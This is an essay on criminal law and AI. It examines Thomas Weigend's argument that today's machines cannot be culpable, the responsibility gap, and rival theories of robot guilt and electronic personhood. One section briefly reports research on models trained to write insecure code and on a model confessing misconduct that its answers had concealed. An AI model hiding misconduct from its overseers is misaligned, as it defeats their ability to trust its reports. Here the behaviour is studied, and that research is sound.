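# Thomas Weigend on machine guilt and the responsibility gap

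## What criminal law requires before it punishes

Criminal law rests largely on personal blame. A court punishes people for wrongs that they committed and could have avoided, and machines that keep learning after they leave the factory make it harder to find such a person. Suppose a self-driving car has crossed thousands of junctions and has learned from them, without anyone programming it to, to mistake one kind of dirty give-way sign for something else in low evening light. One evening it fails to stop and kills a pedestrian. Its makers had tested it thoroughly and did not know about the error, and its owner was sitting in the back, so it is unclear whom a court could convict.

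Thomas Weigend, a professor of criminal law at the University of Cologne, has worked on that question since 2014, partly with co-authors. He argues that a court cannot sensibly convict the car, because today's machines have no conscience and cannot understand punishment. A court can convict the people behind the car, but only for their own intent or carelessness, so there may be nobody to punish for some deaths. He does not rule out that later machines will be different.

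In 2014 Weigend headed Cologne's institute for foreign and international criminal law. He is co-author, with Hans-Heinrich Jescheck, of a textbook on the general part of German criminal law, the rules that apply to every offence (fifth edition 1996). Four of his texts on machines deal with who can be blamed. Gleß and Weigend (2014) set out the argument in German in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* ("Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law"). Sabine Gleß, whose name is spelled Gless in English publications, is a professor of criminal law at Basel. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) recast the argument in English around self-driving cars in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* and added a comparison with the United States. Emily Silverman was then a senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg. In *Convicting Autonomous Weapons?* (2023), Weigend extended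 the question to international law and to weapons that operate without direct human control. In his chapter *Forms of Robot Liability*, in Gless and Whalen-Bridge's *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024), he considers whether a state could punish companies for what their robots do. The first two texts, both jointly written, contain the fullest account of guilt.

German law is the test case throughout because, Gless and colleagues reason, if machine guilt can fit there, it can fit anywhere. Courts in the United States have convicted companies of crimes for more than a century and might stretch their rules again for robots. German doctrine is still rooted in nineteenth-century idealist philosophy and has so far refused to treat anything but a human being as a criminal. But if machine guilt does not fit in German law, that is only weak evidence that it could not fit in American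 law.

### Act, culpability, punishment

The case of the dead pedestrian raises three questions: whether the defendant acted, whether the defendant was culpable, and whether the defendant is the sort of being that a court can punish at all. The third rarely comes up with human defendants, so lawyers had little reason to discuss it before they began to think about companies and machines.

German scholars debated what counts as an "act" mostly in the middle of the twentieth century. On the older, causal view, any willed movement of the body is enough. Gleß and Weigend explain that this excludes an uncontrollable reflex, and that if A throws B onto C, B has not acted. Hans Welzel, who led a later school, defined an act more narrowly as a movement that a person makes in pursuit of a goal, and held that only such conduct concerns the criminal law. An adult driver passes both tests, but whether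 a machine can act depends largely on which test the court applies.

Culpability (*Schuld*, often translated as guilt) means being open to personal blame for a wrongful act. A man who wrongly kills someone may not be culpable if, for example, he was suffering from severe delusions. The classic statement comes from a 1952 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for criminal cases. The court reasoned that human beings are capable of free, responsible and moral self-determination. Once they are morally mature, they can therefore choose right over wrong and obey the law, so others may blame them when they do not. On this reasoning, culpability depends on having been able to act otherwise and to see why it mattered.

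Some brain researchers have since attacked the idea of free choice behind that judgment. Gless and colleagues reply that, whatever neuroscience finds about how decisions are made, people deal with one another on the assumption that adults act freely, and courts attribute acts to adults on the same assumption unless immaturity or mental illness prevents it. This is probably the only reply compatible with a working legal system, but it is open to an objection from scholars who would convict machines. They ask why, if society can assume that people are free without having to find freedom in their brains, it should not one day assume the same about machines.

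The rule against punishment without culpability also has constitutional rank in Germany. Gless and colleagues cite decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court from 1977, 1996 and 2009. In 2009 the court held that even a constitutional amendment could not abolish the rule, because it follows from human dignity, the supreme value of the German constitution. The rule first benefits the humans around the machine, since parliament could not order the courts to convict careful engineers merely because someone has died and a conviction seems called for.

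Legislators wrote the penalties in the criminal codes for human beings. A criminal penalty imposes something unpleasant and also conveys blame to someone who can understand it as blame. The state has other ways to deal with danger. Gleß and Weigend note that the authorities may restrain wild animals and people with severe delusions to protect others, without accusing them of anything. Similarly, the state can take a dangerous car off the road, or order its maker to reprogram it, without holding a trial.

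### Intent and negligence

A culpable person must also have had a certain attitude to the harm, which in the simplest case is intent. If an engineer deliberately programs a self-driving car to run over cyclists, Gleß and Weigend think the engineer can clearly be convicted as the direct perpetrator, because the car is a tool, however clever. Intent is broader in German law than in everyday speech. It also covers people who know that a particular use of the machine may lead to a crime and accept that result, even if they would have preferred another.

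Negligence covers the far more common case in which nobody wanted the harm. A court can convict someone of negligent homicide if their conduct caused the death in a way that the law attributes to them, if they could have foreseen it, and if they did not take the care needed to prevent it. Gless and colleagues give the example of a car maker who sells a car with brakes that are unreliable in bad weather, which the maker could have discovered with proper diligence. They also explain that a court cannot punish someone for negligence if they touch a wire and set off a bomb they had no reason to suspect, or if they are driving a train and see a child on the tracks too late to stop.

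The case of the car with the bad habit falls uneasily between those of the brakes and the wire. The car's makers knew that a learning machine might go wrong in some way, but they did not know, and perhaps could not have known, that it would go wrong with this sign in this light. Weigend and his co-authors do not accept unpredictability as a defence for the *operator*, their collective term for those who make, program, sell or use a machine, because they consider it a reason to take care. They would, however, limit how much care the law may demand. An operator who has taken that much care is not negligent, which leaves the court with no human to convict.

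### Where the responsibility gap comes from

Weigend calls it a responsibility gap when a machine causes serious harm and neither the machine nor any human can properly be blamed. The 2014 German article describes a "diffusion" of responsibility, and the English term appears in the 2016 article. The term goes back to Andreas Matthias, as Oimann (2023) notes in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Robert Sparrow applied the term to weapons in 2007.

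Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that responsibility requires control. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts, could freely decide what to do, and had alternatives to choose from. This works well enough for ordinary machines, because the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. Even a candle comes with implicit instructions that everyone knows. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle is normally the only one to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because candles are not supposed to explode.

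A learning machine breaks this arrangement because its operating rules change while it is in use. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with estimates of how hard each stretch was, and steers by comparing new ground with old. It falls into a hole. The technician on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle went wrong because of data it gathered only after landing. Matthias adds that for some techniques, especially learning by trial and error, mistakes are part of how the machine improves, so a maker who wants the benefit has to allow them. He also imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops through the flat and injures a child. He concludes that nobody has enough control over such events to be justly held responsible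 for them. Society can either give up machines of this kind, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

A criminal lawyer should accept this only in part. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and he makes control over the machine's particular behaviour the test, but negligence has never required such control. The car maker with the bad brakes does not control the skid that kills someone, but it is guilty because it made the careless decision earlier, when it put the car on sale. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a company selling self-learning lifts might have to answer for selling them without proper warning of the dangers. The gap in criminal law is therefore narrower than the one he describes. It arises where the humans took all the care that the law required, or where nobody can show which of them did not.

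Those two possibilities match the two causes Weigend names in his chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge. One is the number of people involved. A car passes through the hands of a design firm, a manufacturer, a software developer, a seller and an owner, often with many employees at each stage. When it kills someone, investigators may be unable to locate the defect, let alone the individual who culpably caused it, and the companies have little reason to help them. Some countries avoid this problem by holding the company itself criminally liable. Germany allows only an administrative fine against a company, and a draft law that would have gone further failed in 2021.

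The other cause is self-learning. Nobody can fully predict or explain the behaviour of a device that draws its own conclusions from data, so it may do harm even though its makers and handlers did everything they could. Gleß and Weigend describe an engineer who discovers only after a series of accidents that a car does not recognise right-of-way signs in certain light or weather. By the fifth accident the engineer knows about the defect and has to act, but may have had no way of knowing about it at the time of the first. Weigend traces the gap for autonomous weapons to the same two causes.

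Weigend treats cases with many contributors and cases with self-learning machines together, but they are different problems. When many people contributed, one of them may well have been careless, but there is no proof. Better records of who built and tested what would presumably help. When the machine learned the fatal behavior by itself and everyone took due care, no one is guilty, so better records would not help. Only this second case tests the principle that punishment requires culpability. Oimann lists confusion with the first, the "problem of many hands", among the reasons writers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist.

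People can also easily overestimate how often the gap will appear. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first death of its kind. As Marta Bo writes in her chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge, Uber was not criminally liable, but in August 2020 prosecutors obtained an indictment of the person behind the wheel, who according to press reports had been streaming a television show shortly before the crash. There was a human in the car with a duty to watch the road. Without that person or that duty, the case would begin to resemble the one at the start.

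### Punishment and compensation

Civil law decides separately who pays the pedestrian's family. It can move a loss from the person who suffered it to someone who ought to bear it, without finding anyone guilty. An owner may be liable simply for keeping a dangerous thing. Private law has long accepted non-human defendants, especially companies, so Gless and colleagues expect it to adapt to robots without much difficulty. They mention liability without fault, special funds for victims and insurance. A more ambitious proposal would make the machine an "electronic person" with its own assets.

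Civil and criminal liability have different thresholds even where both depend on a failing. Gless and colleagues discuss a South Korean woman who was napping on the floor when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair. To win damages in the United States, she would have to show a defect in the robot's design or manufacture, or inadequate instructions or warnings. She might well win even if the manufacturer could not be convicted of criminal negligence, because a prosecutor would have to show that it grossly deviated from reasonable care by taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

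A gap in criminal law need not be a gap in civil law. Gleß and Weigend accept insurance, or civil liability without fault, for harm that society has decided not to punish. Even Matthias, who sees the gap as a threat to the basis of liability, observes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents for which nobody is to blame. But the two areas of law are not completely separate, because German courts have applied many of manufacturers' civil duties in criminal law, including the duties to test a product, monitor it after sale and recall it if necessary. A company that neglects these duties may owe damages while its managers face prosecution for negligent injury or homicide.

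The opening chapter of Gless and Whalen-Bridge concedes that compensation may be the more pressing problem, and that compulsory insurance could solve much of it. But after a serious accident, police and prosecutors must also find out whether anyone committed a crime, even if an insurer has paid.

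## Weigend's case that today's machines cannot be guilty

Police and prosecutors looking for an offender could in principle start with the machine itself. Courts have tried non-humans before. Gleß and Weigend recall that a court in Basel sentenced a cock to death in 1474 on the charge that it had laid an egg from which a basilisk would hatch. Historians still disagree about the purpose of such trials. Farmers may have had a right to kill stray animals that did damage, people may have wanted protection from the devil, or they may have believed that an animal that abandoned its God-given serving role deserved punishment as a human would. The practice ended with the Enlightenment, and German law now treats animals much like things.

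The rule that only humans can be criminals has a history, and it needs a justification. To find one, Weigend and his co-authors ask whether a machine can be a person, whether it can act, whether it makes sense to blame it, and whether punishment would affect it. They mean machines that learn, not pocket calculators or robot mowers, which follow rules that their developers fixed permanently.

### Being a person

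The idea of a person in these texts comes mainly from John Locke and Immanuel Kant. Locke wrote in 1690 that a person must be "capable of a Law, and Happiness and Misery" and conscious of its own past. Through that consciousness a person "owns and imputes to itself past actions" on the same ground as present ones. On this view, a person has to recognise an earlier deed as their own, so a record that links them to it is not enough.

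Kant adds the idea that human beings are free. Because they are conscious of themselves, they see themselves as bound only by laws that they give themselves through reason. They can therefore say of every unlawful act they commit that they could have left it undone. Kant's evidence is the voice of conscience, which people cannot silence however clever their excuses. Gless and colleagues apply this to the law, arguing that because persons regard themselves as responsible, other people may hold them responsible too.

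A robot may learn and make decisions that nobody foresaw, but according to Gless and colleagues it is not conscious of being free, does not understand itself as having a past and a future, and cannot grasp rights and duties. It does not consider whether its actions are good or bad. Gleß and Weigend add that even a learning machine ultimately follows the options in its programming.

The point about programming is the weakest part of the argument, and Gleß and Weigend come close to admitting it. They observe that humans also make their supposedly free decisions within an impenetrable web of genes, upbringing and social surroundings, and that robots may soon seem no more remote-controlled than people do. If humans can be guilty despite these influences, programming alone cannot rule out guilt in machines. The rest of the argument therefore depends on the claim that a machine has no view of its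 own conduct.

American courts convict companies even though they, like today's robots, are not persons in Locke's sense. Gless and colleagues therefore ask whether a court could punish a robot even if it is not a person.

### Acting

The causal theory of action, which requires only a willed movement of the body, is easier for a machine to satisfy. An ordinary vacuum cleaner does not satisfy it, because a human steers it throughout. Nobody steers a learning robot at every moment, so Gleß and Weigend accept that it can make "willed" decisions in this weak sense. They find the theory harder to apply to a search engine, because it has no body to move and calling its output an act would stretch the concept a long way.

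Gless and colleagues call such a definition "thin". On their "thick" definition, an agent acts only if it also decides for itself which goals to pursue. They describe a self-driving car that identifies another vehicle approaching a junction and does not stop because, from what it has learned, it has the right of way. The car selected how to get to its destination but not the destination itself, and it does not know that driving on might matter to the people in the other vehicle. Gleß and Weigend think that setting one's own goals would require at least knowing what one is doing and that it may affect other people's lives.

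Gleß and Weigend treat whether the car forms its own judgments or picks from choices already in its program as a question of how an outside observer assesses the machine. They conclude that the capacity to act is largely a matter of definition. The requirement of an act therefore gives little support to the case against machine guilt, since a court that prefers the thin definition of an act can go straight to culpability.

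### Answering a reproach

A machine clearly cannot be culpable under the reasoning of the 1952 judgment, because nobody regards it as capable of moral self-determination. But Weigend and his co-authors also accept that courts attribute guilt in line with social expectations, and they recognize that such attributions could extend to machines.

Gleß and Weigend reply that a society which attributed guilt to just anything would put the usefulness of criminal law at risk. They think of blame as part of a conversation in which the offender can admit the wrong, dispute it or offer an excuse. To respond in any of these ways, the offender must be able to look back at earlier decisions and judge them by a moral standard, which in everyday language they call having a good or a bad conscience.

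Gless and colleagues compare such an agent with a child, or with a person whose mental illness severely impairs moral reasoning. They argue that it makes little sense to treat either as culpable. They think the functional theory of guilt, which ties guilt to upholding society's norms, leads to the same result, because nobody sees a young child's misdeed as a challenge to the norm.

The comparison with children is helpful because it separates acting from being guilty, since a child can do something on purpose and still not be culpable. A current project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law builds on this and places AI agents in a new category between persons and things. On this account, they may commit crimes intentionally but, like children, are not open to blame or punishment. Machines differ from children, according to the project, because people can intervene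 in a machine's decision-making beforehand by building in a mechanism that makes it comply with the law.

Another difference matters more for Weigend's argument: children grow up. Parents scold a four-year-old partly to produce the conscience that later reproaches will appeal to. If training could do something similar for a machine, the comparison with children would support only a temporary exemption.

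### The drone and the hospitals

Gleß and Weigend explore that possibility with a delivery drone. It must deliver its goods by 5 p.m., limit noise and respect people's privacy, which includes not flying low over hospitals or penthouse flats. It earns points for keeping the rules and loses points for breaking them, losing more for more serious breaches. After each mission the system adds up the points. If the drone has saved time by crossing two hospitals, the heavy loss of points should lead it to take a slightly longer and quieter route next time. The question is whether a court could call the drone guilty if it again chose a route over several hospitals.

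Gleß and Weigend reply that people could certainly say so, but they doubt that it would help resolve the conflict between fast delivery and the patients' need for rest. Saying so would make sense only if a complex points system did for the machine what moral self-assessment and self-control do for a human. The law would then also have to relax its requirement that offenders be able to see that they are doing wrong. The agent would only need to recognise that some conduct is undesirable and rate it negatively "internally" for that reason. Gless and colleagues repeat the idea in 2016 and say that, once this step has been taken, culpable robots will "no longer be out of the question".

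The drone as described does not meet that standard. Suppose it loses ten points for a late delivery and four for each hospital it flies over. If it crosses two hospitals to arrive on time, it loses eight points instead of ten, so it has made the best choice its scoring allows, and any objection should go to the people who set the scores. If it takes the route with the worse score, the likely explanation is a fault or an experiment, since such systems sometimes have to try things out in order to learn. Neither case resembles a person who knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway. The drone treats noise over a hospital only as a deduction of points, and it cannot assess whether that deduction is right.

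A machine would come closer if it understood what the rule was for. Elsewhere in the article, Gleß and Weigend discuss a search engine that completed a woman's name with words such as "prostitution" and "escort service". They explain that if programmers banned those two expressions, the system would not readily infer that "call girl" was unacceptable too. Similarly, a drone that avoided every hospital on its list but flew low over a hospice would have learned the list without learning the reason for it. Moral self-assessment seems to require at least the ability to extend a rule to a new case for the right reason. The machine would also have to apply the rule to its own past conduct without relying on someone else to score it. Gleß and Weigend do not discuss this. They ask for a functional equivalent of conscience but do not explain how anyone would recognise one.

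### Whether punishment reaches the machine

Even if people could blame a machine, they might not be able to punish it. Gleß and Weigend first consider a fine. A robot has no property, and if civil law gave it some, it would not understand that it had any. Its operator or a liability fund would pay the fine instead of the robot.

Destroying or completely reprogramming a robot resembles the death penalty from the outside, but it does not affect the robot as execution would affect a human, at least as long as the robot has no will to live. People who watch the destruction can understand it as condemnation of what the robot did, but the robot cannot. Complete reprogramming is also an odd punishment if one takes Locke seriously, because it may erase the memory that would let the robot recognise the deed as its own.

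Weigend's texts require both that the machine can suffer the penalty as something bad and that it understands the penalty as a response to its own wrongdoing. A machine could meet one requirement without the other. An animal can suffer without understanding a verdict, and one can at least imagine a machine that understands the verdict perfectly and does not mind it. Gless and colleagues describe the last step towards punishable robots as teaching them to associate changes in their surroundings with the wrongfulness of what they did before. The drone already connects lost points with an earlier route, but it lacks the idea that the route was wrong, so this step depends on solving the problem of conscience first.

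Whether a machine can be guilty could matter to humans even while nobody can punish the machine. Gleß and Weigend note that if the law recognised an incomplete kind of responsibility in the machine, a person behind it might bear less responsibility.

### A claim about the present

None of these arguments shows that machines could never be guilty. In 2014 Gleß and Weigend limited their conclusion to the current state of artificial intelligence and the traditional German understanding of a person. If developers produced machines that were aware of themselves and of the law, and were morally and emotionally responsive, their personhood would have to be reconsidered. Gleß and Weigend found it quite conceivable that future machines would have at least an analogue of the human ability to judge one's own conduct morally, but they expected machines able to understand punishment to be a long way off.

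Two years later Gless and colleagues limited their claims to robots "as we know them in 2016". They thought later robots might well become more like humans, and said that personhood might need rethinking if robots gained self-reflection and "something like a conscience". This standard is slightly lower than the one in the German article, which also includes emotional responsiveness.

Weigend reaches the same conclusion about autonomous weapons in a 2023 article he wrote alone. He argues that current law requires conscious moral agency, which the weapons lack. In *Introduction*, which opens the journal issue containing the article, Gaeta and Bo describe it as a reflection on whether holding weapons criminally liable is desirable as well as whether it is possible. A state might have good reasons not to prosecute even a machine that met every condition for guilt.

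Weigend's 2024 chapter, *Forms of Robot Liability*, drops the philosophical argument and does not mention Locke or Kant. It mentions the missing conscience only in connection with companies. Weigend now says that robots at their present stage cannot make free decisions, and that retributive punishment presupposes that they can "in some way feel punished" and can link what happens to them to something they did wrong. He adds that their "grandchildren" may well have the necessary sensitivity to moral blame, and he twice limits his conclusion with the words "at present".

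The remark about free decisions fits badly with the earlier texts. There, Weigend and his co-authors said that people assume one another to be free for social purposes, and they relied mainly on conscience, which was the better argument. If freedom is an assumption, then to say that robots lack it is only to describe what people currently assume about robots, without giving a reason to keep assuming it.

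Weigend does not seem to have returned to the question in print since. He probably wrote the chapter some time before it appeared, because it discusses the European Union's AI Act only as a 2021 proposal, and its opening examples are search engines, driver assistance and cleaning robots. It does not discuss language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can hold a conversation, though they are the obvious test of his condition.

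### Machines that assess their own conduct

A language model can now apologize, explain its mistake and promise to do better when a user tells it that its work was careless, although Gleß and Weigend wrote in 2014 that a machine has no answer to a moral reproach. Language models can also recognize that a ban on "escort service" should cover "call girl".

But the 2014 article already gives a reason to be cautious about machines that apologise. It mentions an online shop that automatically tells customers it is sorry not to have found the right thing for them. Gleß and Weigend warn of the "Eliza effect", in which people unconsciously read human motives into what a machine does. The effect is named after Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist. Language models have learned from text in which countless people apologise, so their apologies are weak evidence of a conscience.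 It is more informative to ask whether a model's reports about itself are true, and whether it has any access to the facts beyond a plausible guess.

There is some evidence that models can, in some sense, know their own tendencies. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as taking risky gambles or writing computer code with security holes, without including any description of the behaviour. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models could often describe it, and one said that the code it wrote was insecure. This knowledge need not involve any view that insecure code is wrong.

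Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, came closer to a moral self-assessment. They had an OpenAI model finish its answer and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, so the model lost nothing by admitting a failing. It often admitted misconduct that its answer had concealed. This comes close to what Gleß and Weigend asked of the drone, which was to recognise undesirable conduct and rate it as such. However, the model confessed because the researchers asked it to and rewarded it for doing so, whereas a person's conscience is supposed to work without prompting, even when an admission would harm that person.

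*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, reports something like a direct test of Locke's requirement that one recognise an earlier act as one's own. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test after altering the model's internal activity so that the idea behind the word was present before the word appeared. This time the model more often answered that it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. It was apparently checking the word against some trace of its own earlier processing, not just rereading the transcript. This ability is unreliable, though. In a related test, Lindsey planted an idea and asked whether the model noticed anything, and the best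 model detected and named the idea only about a fifth of the time.

These results make the flat claim that machines cannot reflect on their own conduct harder to defend than it was in 2014 or 2016. They do not show that a model has a conscience, and whether they are even evidence of one depends on which of Weigend's formulations one adopts. In the drone passage, he asks for a functional equivalent. A model that reliably judged its own conduct, for the right reasons and without prompting, and changed its behaviour as a result, would then have what the law needs. Experiments could show how close today's models are, though the models would probably still fall short on reliability. The 2023 article's conscious moral agency, the 2024 requirement of feeling punished and the passages that draw on Locke all suggest that inner experience is required. On that reading, accurate self-reports would not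 be enough, because a system might produce them without feeling anything.

Weigend and his co-authors never choose between the two. They hardly need to with human defendants, since courts assume that adults have a conscience unless immaturity or illness suggests otherwise, and they convict people who show no remorse. That assumption does not extend to machines, and none of the four texts explains what evidence could take its place.

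## The case for guilty machines and electronic persons

Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, criminal lawyers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, argue in *Guilty Robots?* (2018) that courts do not need that evidence, because they have never had it for human defendants either. They see guilt as a status that people give one another and could one day give to robots. Weigend says theirs is probably the most sophisticated argument so far for making robots criminally responsible.

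### Guilt as a status

No scientist can show that a particular thief was free not to steal a wallet. Simmler and Markwalder still regard freedom as a social fact, even if it is not a biological one, because people treat one another as free and blame one another accordingly. They take the same view of consciousness and self-reflection. On this view, the abilities that Gleß and Weigend say robots lack are abilities that people do not attribute to robots.

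But people cannot attribute guilt to just anything, because blaming has to serve the purpose of criminal law. Simmler and Markwalder take their account of that purpose from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs. If an umbrella leaks, its owner stops relying on it and buys another. If a neighbour steals the umbrella, she goes on insisting that neighbours should not steal, and the thief's punishment assures her and everyone else that they are right to insist. Luhmann calls expectations about umbrellas cognitive and expectations about neighbours normative.

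A person in criminal law is then whoever can disappoint a normative expectation and so cast doubt on the norm. The person must have legal duties, and other people must also guide their own conduct by what the person does. Simmler and Markwalder think that companies meet this test, so a person need not be human.

The self-driving car that missed the dirty give-way sign does not pass this test. People who hear about the accident will trust such cars less in low evening light, but they will not doubt that drivers still have to give way. Simmler and Markwalder say that nobody would declare a robot guilty given current technology, because people do not regard robots as their equals. Simmler and Zingg (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Rechtliche Aspekte sozialer Roboter* ("Legal Aspects of Social Robots"), a report for the Swiss foundation for technology assessment. When a robot breaks a rule,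 they write, people see an accident or a technical failure, and a society that sees it differently is still a long way off.

Simmler and Markwalder nevertheless think it quite possible that this will change. They mention the humanoid robot Nao, which droops its shoulders when it is "sad", and a British experiment in which people avoided lying to a humanoid robot so as not to hurt its feelings. These examples are weak evidence about guilt, because people also spare the feelings of toddlers and dogs without wanting to convict them of crimes.

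### Weigend's replies

In 2014, and again with Silverman in 2016, Gleß and Weigend had already accepted that courts attribute guilt, but only to an accused that can judge its own conduct. Simmler and Markwalder reply that people also attribute this ability, and that an individual's capacities matter only as far as others can see them.

The difference would matter in practice if a robot showed convincing remorse but felt none. Simmler and Markwalder's theory would allow it to be guilty if people generally regarded it as an equal, whereas Weigend's would not. Lasse Quarck, who wants advanced AI to be punishable, agrees with Weigend on this point. Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a hostile review of Quarck's 2025 doctoral thesis, quotes Quarck's warning that a mere Eliza effect, with no real abilities behind it, would be open to abuse. If acting contrite could make a car blameworthy,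 its maker would have a good reason to make it act that way. Simmler and Markwalder could reply that people would stop blaming the car once they discovered the trick, though that might take time.

Weigend's 2024 objection is milder. He finds it unlikely that people will come to have normative expectations of robots, but concedes that nobody can disprove such a prediction. He adds that the term "criminal sanctions" would sound rather old-fashioned in the world Simmler and Markwalder imagine, because it is associated with censure, moral blame and retribution.

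Weigend's remark is only partly fair. Simmler and Markwalder think the most realistic course is for courts to keep reproaching offenders but to apply the concept of guilt according to the reproach's effect on the norm. A robot convicted in such a system would be censured like anyone else, and Weigend would have to rely on his earlier point that it could not understand the censure. But Simmler and Markwalder also describe a more radical reform, associated with the criminal lawyer Tatjana Hörnle, which would drop the reproach, and they call it the most promising in the long run. Weigend's remark is a strong objection to that reform, since a conviction without a reproach looks more like a public announcement that a rule still applies.

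Simmler and Markwalder also deny that an offender has to experience punishment as something bad. Criminologists have argued for decades about whether punishment deters the people who receive it, but courts still impose it. This refutes any demand that punishment must work on the offender, but Weigend also demands that the offender understand it. A burglar can understand why he was sent to prison even if he breaks into another house a week after his release.

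Some supporters of machine guilt start from the responsibility gap instead. Quarck argues that people will lose confidence in the law if AI can do harm unpunished, so the law must be able to punish AI. Spilgies replies that this argument is backwards, because unpunished harm weakens a norm only if people already regard whoever caused it as capable of challenging the norm. Otherwise, he points out, the same reasoning would show that the state needs to punish children. Simmler and Markwalder mostly avoid this mistake because they require society to recognise the robot as a person first, but this means their theory does nothing to close the gap today.

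### Hilgendorf on the meaning of guilt

Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law at Würzburg, asked whether robots can act culpably in a 2012 essay, "Können Roboter schuldhaft handeln?". According to Simmler and Markwalder, he starts from the claim that words get their meaning from usage and definitions, and that definitions cannot be true or false. He calls the belief that words have fixed meanings "essentialism" and thinks it rests on a mistake about language. On this view, lawyers can choose to apply a concept such as criminal responsibility to machines.

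Hilgendorf's argument about language removes one bad objection, that "guilt" simply means human guilt. It gives no reason to change the definition and should not be read as a call to put robots on trial. Simmler and Markwalder agree with him about definitions but do not think language is the main problem. Even if a legislature defined guilt to include robots, people would still regard the fatal crash as a malfunction.

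Other writers have sometimes cited Hilgendorf for more than he says. Quarck cites a 2015 essay of his to support the claim that most AI researchers consider human-level AI only a matter of time. Spilgies checked the reference and found that the essay discusses philosophical questions about autonomous robots and presents the views of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Simmler and Zingg also cite Hilgendorf in connection with the electronic person, but in a discussion of civil liability, not guilt.

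### Beck and the diffusion of responsibility

Susanne Beck, a professor at Hannover, takes different views on civil status and criminal responsibility. *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020) is about how criminal responsibility spreads out until nobody clearly carries it. Beck imagines a self-driving taxi whose driver is watching a film. The car fails to detect a white lorry standing across the road because the sun is shining on its tarpaulin, bounces off it and badly injures a pedestrian. The programmer had not thought of this, and the licensing authority had approved the car.

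Beck resists blaming whichever human could have intervened last. She cites an estimate that a driver who is only supervising a car needs between 6 and 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. She argues that if society lets people use machines because machines decide faster and with better information, it cannot hold the user responsible for every wrong decision. Her rule of thumb is that the harder it is, psychologically or physically, for someone to overrule the machine, the less the law should treat the result as that person's doing.

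Beck does not conclude that courts should punish machines, which she calls politically unimaginable for the foreseeable future. She also opposes a purely functional criminal law without individual responsibility, because holding one another responsible is part of how citizens see each other and is connected with human dignity. That puts her closer to Weigend than to Simmler and Markwalder. She would leave collective liability and insurance to civil and public law, but wants criminal law to keep some role. Convicting someone shows that a norm matters in a way that compensation does not, and a victim may not consider money a sufficient response to an injury.

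Four years earlier, in an English article that Simmler and Markwalder discuss, Beck had suggested an electronic person for criminal law as well, as a separate status without the usual foundations of individual guilt. This need not contradict her 2020 article, where her remark about punishing machines is a political forecast. But anyone who cites "Beck's electronic person" in an argument about guilt should say which proposal they mean.

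### The electronic person in civil law

Beck's civil-law proposal is much more concrete. As Simmler and Zingg describe it, the state would keep a register of robots, give each one a number and record how much money was available to meet claims against it. People could look up a robot before dealing with it and judge the risk. Anyone it injured, its contractual partners and the authorities would all know where to direct a claim. Beck insists that this must not release the people involved from their own responsibility.

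None of this requires a conscience. Malte-Christian Gruber, another German-speaking legal scholar, has argued that robots could have partial legal capacity, mainly to hold assets, without the moral status of a human being. Gleß and Weigend likewise accept that civil law could make a machine liable. The difficulties are practical, since someone has to put money into the robot's fund, and lawmakers would have to decide which robots qualify and whether they are liable without fault. Simmler and Zingg note that compulsory insurance or shared liability funds could also compensate victims, so it is unclear what the new legal person would add.

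In a February 2017 resolution on civil-law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an electronic person as one option for the future. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission. They argued, among other things, that robots do not fit the model of a company, because human beings represent and direct a company. The Commission did not take up the proposal. Weigend notes that its 2021 draft of the AI Act relied mainly on regulating the sale of certain systems and on the responsibility of manufacturers and users. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does not create electronic persons either. The Swiss government had decided in 2017 that it did not need to look into the matter further.

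Simmler and Markwalder are more open to robot guilt than most, but they argue that robots would not have become capable of crime even if the Parliament's proposal had become law. Civil law needs someone who can pay, which a legislature can create by statute, whereas criminal law needs someone whom people regard as a fellow member of society. They argue that electronic personhood could at most follow from people coming to regard robots this way, and could not bring it about.

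### If companies, why not robots?

Companies are the favourite example of people who want to extend criminal law to robots. A company has no body or conscience, but many legal systems still convict companies. Weigend calls this a "legal trick" and admits that corporate criminal liability is based more on practical crime prevention than on consistent theory. This might suggest that he would accept the same trick for robots if it were useful.

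He replies that companies, unlike robots at present, can make decisions through their boards and other official bodies, compensate victims and reform the way they work. The threat of a fine can also deter their managers. Engineers may be able to improve a robot by reprogramming or retraining it, but the robot takes no part in this, whereas managers take part in reforming their company.

The most important of these differences is that the people who run a company understand what a fine is for and can act on it. If a court fines a delivery company after a fatal accident, the board may decide to buy better sensors. If the court fined the van instead, an owner or an insurer would pay, and the van would keep driving the same way until a human changed it. The other differences matter less. A robot with a registered fund could compensate victims quite well, and retraining might change a car more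 reliably than a fine changes a carmaker.

Punishing the van could also make matters worse. Spilgies cites several German authors who object that punishing AI relieves the people behind it of responsibility and yet penalises them, because the machine is theirs. This is less troubling when a company is punished, because the managers who feel the pressure can often prevent the next offence. Weigend himself suggests punishing companies for some of the harm their robots do.

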